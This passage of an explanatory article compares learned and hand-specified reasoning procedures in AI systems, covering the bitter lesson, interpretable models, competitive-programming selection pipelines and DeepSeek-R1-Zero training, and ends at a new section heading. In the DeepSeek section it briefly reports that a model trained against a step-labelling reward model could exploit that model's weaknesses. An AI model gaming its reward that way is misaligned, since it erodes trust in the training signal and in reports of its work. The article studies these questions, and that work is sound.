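# Learned and hand-specified reasoning procedures in AI systems: accuracy, interpretability and verification

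## What learned and hand-specified reasoning procedures are

A reasoning procedure is the series of steps by which an AI system gets from a question to an answer. The procedure is hand-specified if people write down the steps and make the system follow them. It is learned if the system acquires the steps through training, from examples or from trial and error, in which case nobody wrote them and possibly nobody knows what they are. The expert systems of the 1980s ran on hand-written rules, while the most capable systems today rely heavily on learning. This change has brought large gains in accuracy on many tasks, but it is less clear what people have given up in return.

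Two people at a school make timetables in different ways. A deputy head follows a sheet of rules: place the science classes first, because there are only two laboratories, then the part-time teachers, then everyone else, and if two classes clash, move the smaller one. A colleague who has done the job for twenty years puts classes where they seem to belong, without written rules. She finishes sooner but can only partly explain why she put chemistry on Tuesday. Anyone can read the sheet and see in advance that it will fail in a year when a laboratory closes, but nobody can inspect her habit that way. Anyone can check either finished timetable by looking for a teacher who has to be in two rooms at once.

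### Where a procedure can sit

Most current systems of this sort are built around a language model, a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text and writes its answers by repeating that prediction. A reasoning procedure in such a system can be in the model's weights, the text it writes, the software around it, or a separate checker.

The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021) reports that GPT-3, the largest model in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Any method a model has for adding two numbers or spotting a clash between two classes is stored in its weights, and no engineer put it there by hand. One way to instil such a method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final result, and training adjusts the weights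 to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Because the program checks only the result, the steps themselves are found through training.

A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. A reasoning model is trained to write a long series of such steps. Writing them takes more computation, and all the computation used to answer, whether for longer reasoning or more attempts, is usually called "test-time compute". Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit longer reasoning with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A chain of thought looks a lot like the deputy head's sheet, but the model wrote it, and its steps may not match the process that produced the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely the two match.

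The harness is the software around the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and maintains state. People usually write the harness, so it contains many of today's hand-specified procedures. For example, a harness might require the model to draft a plan, write three versions, test each and submit the best, whether or not the model would have followed those steps without the requirement.

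A checker, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker, accepts or rejects a finished output. Checkers matter when interpreting pass@k, a common score that measures the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^k, or about 65% for ten attempts and over 99% for fifty. That is a real ability if a checker can pick out a correct attempt, but without a checker the user doesn't know which of the fifty answers to believe.

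Almost no system is purely learned or purely hand-specified. According to AI100, Dr. Fill, which came first in the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, combined deep learning with older AI techniques and some crossword-specific knowledge. OpenAI's programming system o1-ioi combined a trained model with a hand-built selection routine. Even reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on a check that someone specified. It is therefore usually more useful to compare systems by who or what decided how they perform a particular step.

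### The bitter lesson

The best-known general argument for leaving such decisions to the machine is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, claims that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have eventually outperformed the alternatives by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Because a research project is short, researchers work as though the amount of computation available were fixed, and they try to improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and simpler methods running on much more powerful computers outperform these systems. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, for instance, entrants that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical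 methods that did far more calculation.

Sutton's bitter lesson is that methods that keep improving as computation grows beat methods that rest on knowledge of the domain. The first group includes both search and learning, so the lesson is not quite that learned procedures beat hand-specified ones, although people often use it that way. In Sutton's chess example, the IBM machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by search, which means working through possible moves and replies. People wrote the search, and Sutton grants that learning played no big part in it, so in the terms used here Deep Blue was almost entirely hand-specified.

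Deep Blue also used a lot of chess knowledge. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that their machine searched an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, and scored positions with about 8,000 features, most of which people had created and tuned by hand. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team judged the search acceptable and spent the vast majority of its time on the scoring. One new rule gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn might soon capture something, and the team thought this rule was critical in the second game of the rematch. The team also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so we can't tell from the result how much the added knowledge contributed. When the team used an automatic method to examine the weights for pawns sheltering the king, it found that the hand-tuned values were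 systematically too low, which gives Sutton's argument a little support.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the main objection to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learned systems still depend on human ingenuity, but that people now apply it in different places. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed their front ends to handle objects anywhere in the frame. People also choose the architecture and training regime, and they supply knowledge by labeling millions of training images. Brooks wants to count the total cost, including electricity and the budgets that only very large companies have.

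It is fair to count such design as human input, but most of Sutton's historical record still stands, because designing a network that tolerates shifted images is a much weaker kind of instruction than writing down how to recognise a bird. The 2021 panel thought the answer probably lay in between. It also thought the dominance of deep learning might be coming to an end, a forecast that has not held up. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) offers a better refinement, accepting the bitter lesson but separating knowledge of a domain from specialisation on it. In protein folding, for example, builders may need to know less and less about proteins, but the system may still do better if it works on nothing else.

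Language models are hard to classify. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they train on what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards draws on both human text and experience, since it adds trial and error to a model first trained on that text. Sutton accepted that such a system can have a real goal in mathematics, finding the proof, but he did not extend this to learning about the physical world.

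### Whether accuracy costs interpretability

Even if Sutton is broadly right about performance, it does not follow that the better-performing system has to be one nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She says that in years of work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance, she had not found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

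Her central example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

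(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an additional rule stays only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

Contrary to what one would guess, the readable rule list is the learned one. Experts designed COMPAS, which Rudin says would probably be interpretable if its owner published it, but it is a trade secret. A learned procedure can therefore be readable, and people outside the company may be unable to inspect a hand-specified one.

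Rudin argues that models that are both accurate and readable should often exist. Her argument relies on what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose accuracy on some dataset comes within a chosen margin of the best. Because data are finite, many quite different models often do about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some simple models. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect such models, but it doesn't guarantee that they exist or that anyone can find them.

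She also opposes the usual fallback of keeping the black box and attaching an explanation. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. The size of the error is hard to measure. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, damaged explanations by known amounts and found that some established quality measures scored the damaged versions above the intact ones.

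Recent evidence on accuracy is mixed but mostly supports Rudin on the kinds of problems she wrote about. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a readable model scored 0.8430 in one condition, against 0.8440 for a large pretrained network called TabICL. The readable model processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about nineteen minutes. However, the review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison over 16 pharmaceutical classification tasks in which opaque models were more accurate by a limited amount.

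The main objection is that Rudin's evidence does not extend to problems like programming or Go. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of priors. She grants that for pixels and sound the choice of algorithm does affect performance. Her answer for images is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with learned examples of heads and feathers, about as accurately as the network it came from. But a programming problem or a Go position is much more like pixels than like a table, and solving it takes many dependent steps, whereas a risk score takes one prediction.

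*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) points out that building a readable model as accurate as a black box takes a lot of subject expertise. Rudin accepts this but thinks the work is worth it when a flawed model could keep someone in prison.

### Interpretability, verification and reliability

People tend to use "opaque" for a lack of interpretability, verification or reliability, which are different things. Interpretability is how far people can work out, from a system's code, weights or text, what procedure it follows. Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a procedure or its output meets a stated requirement. Reliability is how consistently a system performs on inputs unlike those its builders used or tested, including inputs an opponent has chosen to make it fail.

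A system can have one of these properties without the others. Nobody can read the experienced colleague's habits, but a check of her finished timetable can establish that it contains no clashes. The check cannot establish that the teachers will like it, because verification is always relative to a stated requirement. Deep Blue's designers knew how every part worked, but nobody could prove that its moves were best, and its non-deterministic parallel search made faults harder to track down. A model can also score well without being reliable. Rudin describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which reflected the equipment rather than the patient. Such a model can score well in one hospital and much worse in another that uses different machines.

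### What a fair comparison holds equal

Ideally, a comparison of learned and hand-specified procedures would keep everything else the same, most importantly the base model, the amount of computation and the familiarity with the task.

The base model matters because a new harness is often released with a new model, which makes their effects hard to separate. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and the harness as a single system to be tested. The survey *Agent Harness for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) cites order-of-magnitude gains in reliability from redesigning the harness without changing the model. Poor results can therefore come from a poor harness around a good model, or from an old model in a good harness.

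A comparison is fair on computation only if both procedures get the same number of attempts and the same amount of time. Comparing a pass@50 score with the result of a single attempt gives very little evidence of which procedure is better. If Brooks is right, the comparison should also include the resources used in training, though these are much harder to compare with the hours engineers spent writing rules.

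Familiarity with the test is the easiest factor to overlook. A model may have met similar problems in training, and the people who write a harness may have adjusted it to the very test they report. Deep Blue's builders added features in response to Kasparov's 1996 games and prepared openings specifically for him, though none of those openings came up. Rudin describes a related bias in published research, where researchers tune their own method carefully and the baseline hardly at all, and she questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Comparisons between language-model systems often have the same problem, even though the systems are closer in age. For instance, OpenAI's o1-ioi and its successor o3 differ in both the trained model and the hand-built pipeline, so the gap between their scores cannot all be attributed to the pipeline.

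## Competitive programming: a hand-built pipeline and the model that outscored it

OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3 are probably the clearest case of a company building a hand-specified procedure, soon doing without it, and publishing scores for both systems. In competitive programming, contestants write programs to solve set problems. The organisers run each program on hidden test cases with limits on time and memory, so a correct program still fails if it is too slow. Because a computer does the marking, contests suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and people can compare very different systems by their scores.

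The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for high school students. In 2024 it set six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants had ten hours in total. Each problem consists of subtasks with different limits on the input, so a program that is too slow for the largest inputs can still earn some of the points. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keeps the best result on each subtask, so a wrong submission only uses up one of the 50.

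Under rules like these, anyone who can write many programs and choose well among them has an advantage. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was the first system to do this on a large scale. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaCode wrote about 100,000 programs per problem, then used clustering and ranking to pick ten. Its results were comparable to the top 54% of participants on CodeForces, a website that hosts live contests. AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs per problem and did better than 85% of participants. People designed the selection method in both systems.

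### The o1-ioi pipeline

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI adapted this approach for the 2024 IOI. The team continued the reinforcement learning of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on hard programming problems. The resulting model could write a C++ program, run it and revise it within a single attempt. The team built a procedure around the model to decide what to submit.

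The procedure starts by splitting each problem into its subtasks. The team made a separate copy of the problem for each one, with the information about the others removed, and sampled 10,000 programs from the model for each copy. (El-Kishky and colleagues give 10,000 per subtask when they describe the method but 10,000 per problem when they report the contest, so the total could be several times smaller than it first appears.)

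The pipeline then needed test inputs, because the organisers publish only a few examples. The team prompted the model to write generators, programs that produce random inputs, and collected 256 inputs for each subtask. A faulty generator can produce an invalid input, such as a list longer than the problem permits. So the model also wrote validators, programs that check whether an input obeys the rules, and the pipeline kept an input only if at least 75% of the validators accepted it.

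Every candidate program runs on these inputs, and programs that give the same output on all of them go into the same cluster. Clustering does not require the correct outputs. If a problem has only one right answer for each input, all correct programs fall into the same cluster, while incorrect programs often give different outputs from one another. Clustering also saves submissions, because if one program in a cluster fails the hidden tests, the others probably will too.

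To rank the clusters, the pipeline gives each program a score. A learned scoring function estimates its quality, and the program loses points for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public examples. The cluster's score is then

(average score of its programs) − (penalty for each submission already made from it).

The penalty moves the search to other clusters when the top-ranked one keeps failing. The team set the weights by random search, simulating the whole submission process on IOI problems from earlier years.

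Finally, the pipeline submits up to 50 programs per problem. It rotates through the subtasks, starting with the hardest, and each time submits the best program from the best cluster. It stops working on a subtask once a program gets full marks. When a harder subtask includes all the cases of a solved one, the pipeline also discards any program whose outputs differ from the successful program's on the easier cases. It had no such reliable outputs to compare against when it formed the clusters.

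People specified the order of the steps and the rules for moving between them, while the model wrote the programs, the generators and the validators. The scoring function was also learned. The pipeline is hand-specified mainly in that people designed the procedure for reducing the model's 10,000 attempts to 50 submissions.

El-Kishky and colleagues report these scores on the 2024 problems, where a gold medal needed about 360 points:

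| System | How it chose programs | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 (average) |
| o1-ioi | Hand-built pipeline | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computation used, out of 1,024 | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi scored its 213 points in the live contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. The pipeline scored 57 points more than random selection, while lifting the submission limit scored 206 more. The pipeline therefore recovered a little over a quarter of the points available from better selection. The model could write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the pipeline did not select most of them.

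If one program in a thousand is correct, a pool of 10,000 will contain about ten correct programs, but 50 submissions chosen at random from it have only about a 5% chance of including at least one.

The pipeline made a larger difference on CodeForces. OpenAI simulated past contests there and estimated a rating for each system. The ratings work much like chess ratings, and the probability that contestant A finishes above contestant B is roughly

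1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2214. By the formula, the version with the full pipeline would finish above the version with no selection about 91% of the time. The simplest rule, the one any contestant would think of, supplied 285 of the 407 points.

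### How o3 checked its own programs

o3 reached 2724 on CodeForces, which by the same formula puts it above o1-ioi with its full pipeline about 95% of the time. It had gone through much more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not give it a procedure for splitting problems, generating tests or clustering programs. Its prompt contained the problem, the limits on the input and any public examples.

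El-Kishky and colleagues report that, given only this, o3 often wrote two programs when an answer was hard to check. One was a brute-force program, which is simple but slow because it tries every possibility, and the other used a faster method that is easier to get wrong. o3 ran both on small inputs and compared the results before submitting the fast program.

The published example is a problem about strings. o3 wrote a test that generates random strings of the letters a and b, from one to four letters long, and goes through the permitted values of a second number, m. For each case, the slow program lists all the possible answers in order. The test then runs the fast program to find the first, middle and last items on the list, and reports a mismatch if any differs. The test makes at most thirty comparisons, and the fast program passed them all.

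El-Kishky and colleagues describe this as a partial version of the strategy that people had designed for o1-ioi. Both run programs on generated inputs, but they give different kinds of evidence. Clustering shows which programs produce the same outputs, and many programs can make the same mistake. A brute-force program supplies an expected answer from a method that is much harder to get wrong. But tests on four-letter strings can't show that a program is too slow for a string of a hundred thousand letters, and if o3 has misread the problem, both of its programs may be wrong in the same way.

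El-Kishky and colleagues don't report how often o3 did this or how many errors it caught. An example also can't show whether training created the strategy or made an existing one more frequent. They still conclude that techniques like this were a "more than adequate replacement" for the hand-built pipeline.

### Whether the learned procedure explains the difference

The scores don't establish that conclusion, since the extra training could have made o3 a better programmer under almost any method of checking. o1-ioi could also run and revise its programs during an attempt, so it too tested some of its own work rather than relying entirely on people to do so. In OpenAI's results, every comparison that holds the model fixed favours the hand-built strategy: 213 points against 156 at the IOI, and 2214 against 1807 on CodeForces.

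Two experiments missing from OpenAI's work would help most here. Putting o3's programs through o1-ioi's pipeline would show whether o3 made the pipeline redundant or merely did well without it. Preventing o3 from testing its programs would show how much the testing contributed to its score.

o3 also took the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had one live attempt. The OpenAI team checked that the problems came after o3's training data and searched for copies in the training set, so it is unlikely that o3 had seen the answers. But a team that runs a test afterwards can try several arrangements and report one, which a live contestant can't do.

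The o3 result also depended on a hand-specified rule, though one far simpler than clustering. At the IOI, the model produced 1,024 programs per problem, and people chose to keep the 50 on which it had spent the most computation.

o3 had more help on CodeForces. To reach its rating of 2724, the system sampled 1,162 programs per problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. El-Kishky and colleagues published results for each problem, which allow an estimate of how much the ranking contributed. On fourteen problems, between 1 and 25 of the 1,162 programs were correct. Ten random submissions per problem would solve about one of the fourteen on average, whereas o3 solved eight with ranking. So o3's system, like o1-ioi's, had to find rare correct programs in a large pool, but it used a learned function where o1-ioi had used a longer list of rules.

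The results show that a model with more training and simple selection can beat an earlier model with elaborate selection, using far fewer samples. They leave open how much elaborate selection would improve the stronger model, if at all.

### GenCluster

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA later ran a comparison that comes much closer to answering this, although with a different model. They had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the six 2025 IOI problems. They then tried several ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem from the same pool.

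The paper's own method, GenCluster, follows o1-ioi through the clustering stage, including the 75% rule for validators. It then holds a tournament in which each cluster is represented by its program with the longest reasoning. Each representative has ten matches against those of randomly chosen clusters. In each match, the model reads both programs and picks the one it judges better. Submissions start with the clusters that have the most wins.

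Choosing programs at random scored 300.10 points, and GenCluster scored 446.75, above the gold threshold of 438.3. Both methods chose from the same model's programs, so the difference of about 147 points comes from selection. Samadi and colleagues did only one run with 5,000 programs, so small differences between methods could be due to chance, but a gap this large is unlikely to be.

Most of the gain came from the model's judgments. When the team ranked clusters by size, the score was 299.87, no better than chance. On problems this hard most programs are wrong, and the largest cluster is probably often a group of programs that share a mistake. Ranking clusters by the model's judgments instead raised the score to 406.49, even when a random member represented each cluster. Using the member with the longest reasoning added the remaining 40 points. The hand-written structure, in which clusters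 played matches that the model judged, therefore helped a lot, but mainly because it gave the model manageable questions.

GenCluster also casts some doubt on the rule that OpenAI used for o3. When Samadi and colleagues submitted the programs with the longest reasoning, they scored 277.36, below random choice. Long reasoning was useful for choosing between programs that behaved alike, but across the whole pool it may often have been a sign of confused reasoning. If the same was true of o3, better selection could have raised its score above 395.64. But o3 was trained differently, so the relation between reasoning length and correctness could easily be different.

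The pipeline used a lot of computation. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the tournament took about as many again. The pipeline still missed some good programs. The best program was in one of the top 50 clusters for 35 of the 39 subtasks, but each problem's 50 submissions had to cover all of its subtasks.

### GenCorrect and the 2026 IOI

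Both pipelines so far generate all their programs before choosing among them. Human contestants instead look at the score of one submission before writing the next. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) built this feedback into GenCorrect, a five-round procedure described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*.

In each round the model writes up to 200 programs, and the harness picks ten that differ as much as possible. It starts from one program and repeatedly adds the candidate c that maximises

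min over z in C of [1 − sim(c, z)],

where C is the set of programs already picked and sim(c, z) measures how similar two programs are. In other words, it adds the candidate whose nearest neighbour in the set is furthest away. Every remaining candidate then joins the pick it most resembles, and the harness submits the most promising program from each of the ten groups. The next round's prompt includes the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to preserve what already works and to help with what doesn't.

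On the 2025 IOI problems, the team's smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, scored 291 without GenCorrect and 468 with it. The first score is the average for a single attempt at each problem and the second uses 50 submissions, so they are not quite comparable. After the first round of GenCorrect, with ten submissions and no feedback, the score was 360.6. The four rounds with feedback added 107.6 points. Submitting 200 separately written programs, far more than the contest permits, gave 461. GenCorrect scored slightly higher with a quarter of the submissions, although the model wrote up to five times as many programs.

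The training and the procedure also suited each other. The team first trained the model to imitate reasoning by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which raised its single-attempt score from 130 to 280. The examples included attempts to improve an earlier program, which GenCorrect later requires. Reinforcement learning then added 11 points. It's hard to say how much of the later gain came from the hand-written loop and how much from the model's ability to use it. The larger model, Ultra-CC, scored 343.9 after the first round, slightly below the smaller one, but finished at 502, so the same loop produced a larger gain in a model that could make better use of feedback.

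The team then prepared a version of Ultra-CC for the 2026 IOI, held in Tashkent in August with 375 participants (Zhong, *IOI 2026*). It ran during the contest, before the problems were public, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. It scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human and a gold threshold of 361.12. According to Ficek and colleagues, no AI system had previously outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set. The IOI did not supervise the run, and the system used up to 760 high-end NVIDIA processors, far more computing power than a contestant's laptop has.

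The team relied so much on selecting among programs that they accepted a lower score per attempt in order to generate more of them. They stored the model's weights at lower precision, which made it 3.7 times faster but cut its single-attempt result on the 2025 problems from 59.4% of the points to 52.8%. For the last round, they also expanded the pool from 200 programs to 1,000 and ranked them with methods borrowed from GenCluster.

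The evidence that the contest-specific changes helped is much weaker than the evidence for GenCorrect itself. Ficek and colleagues later ran the ordinary five-round GenCorrect five times on the same problems. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls well within that range, so the general procedure could have produced it without the changes.

### General-purpose models at the contests

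OpenAI meanwhile moved towards simpler harnesses. It trained no special model for the 2025 IOI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), it used several general-purpose reasoning models, with another model and a basic heuristic to choose the submissions. The system ranked sixth against 330 human participants. Samadi and colleagues list its score as 533.29, far above GenCluster's on the same problems, and note that OpenAI has not disclosed its method or how much computation it used. Because the result came from an actual contest, o3's retrospective score is much less likely to have been a product of hindsight.

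A month later OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved eleven. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying there was "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". GPT-5 and an experimental model wrote the programs, which they could compile and test, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The first submission was correct on eleven problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that GPT-5 struggled with the hardest problem, which the experimental model solved on the ninth submission. Some software must have passed programs from one model to the other, so Rohaninejad presumably meant that nobody wrote rules for this particular contest.

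Google's entry appears to have had more structure. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, describe several Gemini agents that each proposed a solution, ran tests and then revised their work based on all the agents' attempts. The system solved ten problems, including one that no university team solved. The organisers confirmed the solutions but did not examine the system, and the two companies' models also differed, so the result is weak evidence of which arrangement was better.

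The AtCoder World Tour Finals have an exact-answer division and a heuristic division, which uses open-ended problems in which a program can always score a little higher. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* reports that the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat a custom OpenAI model by about 9.5% in the 2025 heuristic final. OpenAI won both divisions in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system solved all five exact problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists could solve, and finished with 8,300 points against the runner-up's 4,300.

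Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described the 2026 system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness to increase test-time compute. The harness was much smaller than o1-ioi's. After the 2025 IOI, OpenAI's Noam Brown had suggested that within a year the model itself might do better than any scaffold the team could devise. The AtCoder result doesn't show whether he was right, because OpenAI published no score for the model without its harness. The system failed several times on problem D before solving it after about three hours, and the extra attempts quite possibly made the difference.

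Elaborate harnesses have also continued to win some contests. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built ALE-Agent around several leading models, and it came first against 804 human participants in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, using about $1,300 of computation. Heuristic contests give a harness a score to improve at every step, which is even better guidance than the subtask scores GenCorrect uses.

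### What people and training each contribute

A selection procedure can only help when the model writes a correct program sometimes but not reliably. This was true of both o1-ioi and gpt-oss-120b at the IOI. At the 2025 ICPC, the first submission was correct on eleven of twelve problems, so selection could add very little. By October 2026 it could add little at the IOI either. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard, lists Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. So the value of a given pipeline falls as models improve, as Sutton would predict, but people can restore it by moving to harder problems, as NVIDIA did when it paired a better model with a longer loop.

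Training enables the model to write correct programs, which ranking cannot do. Its benefits also transfer better to other tasks. El-Kishky and colleagues tested o1 on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 software projects without public test cases. The filter that gave o1-ioi most of its gain on CodeForces relies on such tests and would not work there, but training still helped. o1-preview solved about 10 percentage points more of the tasks than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o, and o1 added another 3.

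The hand-built pipeline is easier to audit. An engineer can find out why o1-ioi submitted a particular program by looking up its cluster, its score and the penalties. When an experimental model makes the choice, there may be a written explanation, but there is no rule to look up. In both cases the programs are ordinary code and are judged by the same hidden tests. Passing those tests is good evidence that a program works, but it doesn't prove that the program is correct on every permitted input.

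People can also predict what a written pipeline will do when conditions change, which is harder with a learned habit. An informal experiment in November 2026 illustrates the difference. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes giving three current models problems from a CodeForces contest held five days earlier. On one problem, GPT-6.2 Astra had to work in a sandbox where it could run commands but not save files, so it had nowhere to put a compiled program. It rewrote its test cases as conditions that the compiler had to check, and so tested its program without running it. Nobody had specified that step, and an o1-ioi pipeline in the same sandbox would have stopped.

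Only one of the 519 human contestants had solved the harder problem. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each returned a program within about a quarter of an hour, and both programs matched a brute-force checker on every small case. The testers had switched off Claude Opus 5.5's tools for its first run. After seven and a half minutes of reasoning, it replied with a command to write and run a brute-force program that would check its conjecture. This kind of checking had helped o3 a lot, but without tools the command could not run, and Claude had submitted no solution. A single run is little evidence of how often this happens, but even a very basic harness could have caught the failure by sending back to the model any answer that contained no program.

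## How reinforcement learning builds a reasoning strategy: a controlled experiment

o3's brute-force check left open whether training creates such strategies or only makes more frequent what a model has already picked up from human writing. The answer affects how well people can predict a learned procedure. If reinforcement learning only changes frequencies, engineers can find most of what it will produce by sampling the model many times beforehand. If it builds new procedures, they can't.

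This is hard to settle for a large model because researchers rarely know everything in its pretraining data, the text it learns to predict in the first stage of training. In 2026 a team at University College London avoided this problem by training a small model on an artificial language whose rules the team had generated.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The question became prominent in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers had usually trained earlier reasoning models on worked examples first. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, explain that they skipped this stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They started from a base model, which had only been pretrained, and prompted it to write its reasoning before its answer.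 They rewarded it for answering correctly and for keeping to this format, regardless of the content of its reasoning.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same question with one another. The model writes a group of G attempts, 16 in this case, and attempt i receives an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

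where r_i is its own reward. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts.

Its single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's attempts also grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its own work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, tracks ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and finds that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and the report credits that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. DeepSeek treats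 the shift toward reflection as the model's own evolution, but the higher limit probably explains part of the timing.

The team had also tried to give training more guidance, with little success. In one trial, they used a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step instead of only the answer. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a given step was correct. Human labeling would not scale, and a model trained to label steps would have weaknesses that the main model could exploit.

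The other trial used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores a tree of possible continuations and uses a learned value model to estimate how promising each one is. A text can continue in far more ways than a board game can, so the team capped the number of continuations, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The team also found it difficult to train a value model accurate enough to guide the search.

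These were one company's early trials, and *DeepSeek-R1* says that both methods can help when a trained model answers questions. *DeepSearch* (2025) later put tree search back into training, with branches 256 tokens long. The failures also don't clearly support Sutton's bitter lesson, since search is one of the two general methods he recommends.

### What readable reasoning cost

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did not depend on the reasoning, so training did not favor clear reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an additional reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Further rounds of training used broader data.

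After training on the readable examples alone, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples. Later training raised the score to 79.8%, but the final R1 still did worse than R1-Zero on a Chinese olympiad, scoring 78.8% against 88.1%. In programming, R1 did much better than R1-Zero, with a CodeForces rating of 2029 against 1444.

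R1 also had more training on more kinds of data, so these scores can't isolate the effect of making its reasoning readable. In a better test, DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters with and without the language reward. Mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Keeping to one language therefore seems to have had little effect on accuracy, but it is a weak standard of readability, because a chain of thought can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

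### The dispute over new abilities

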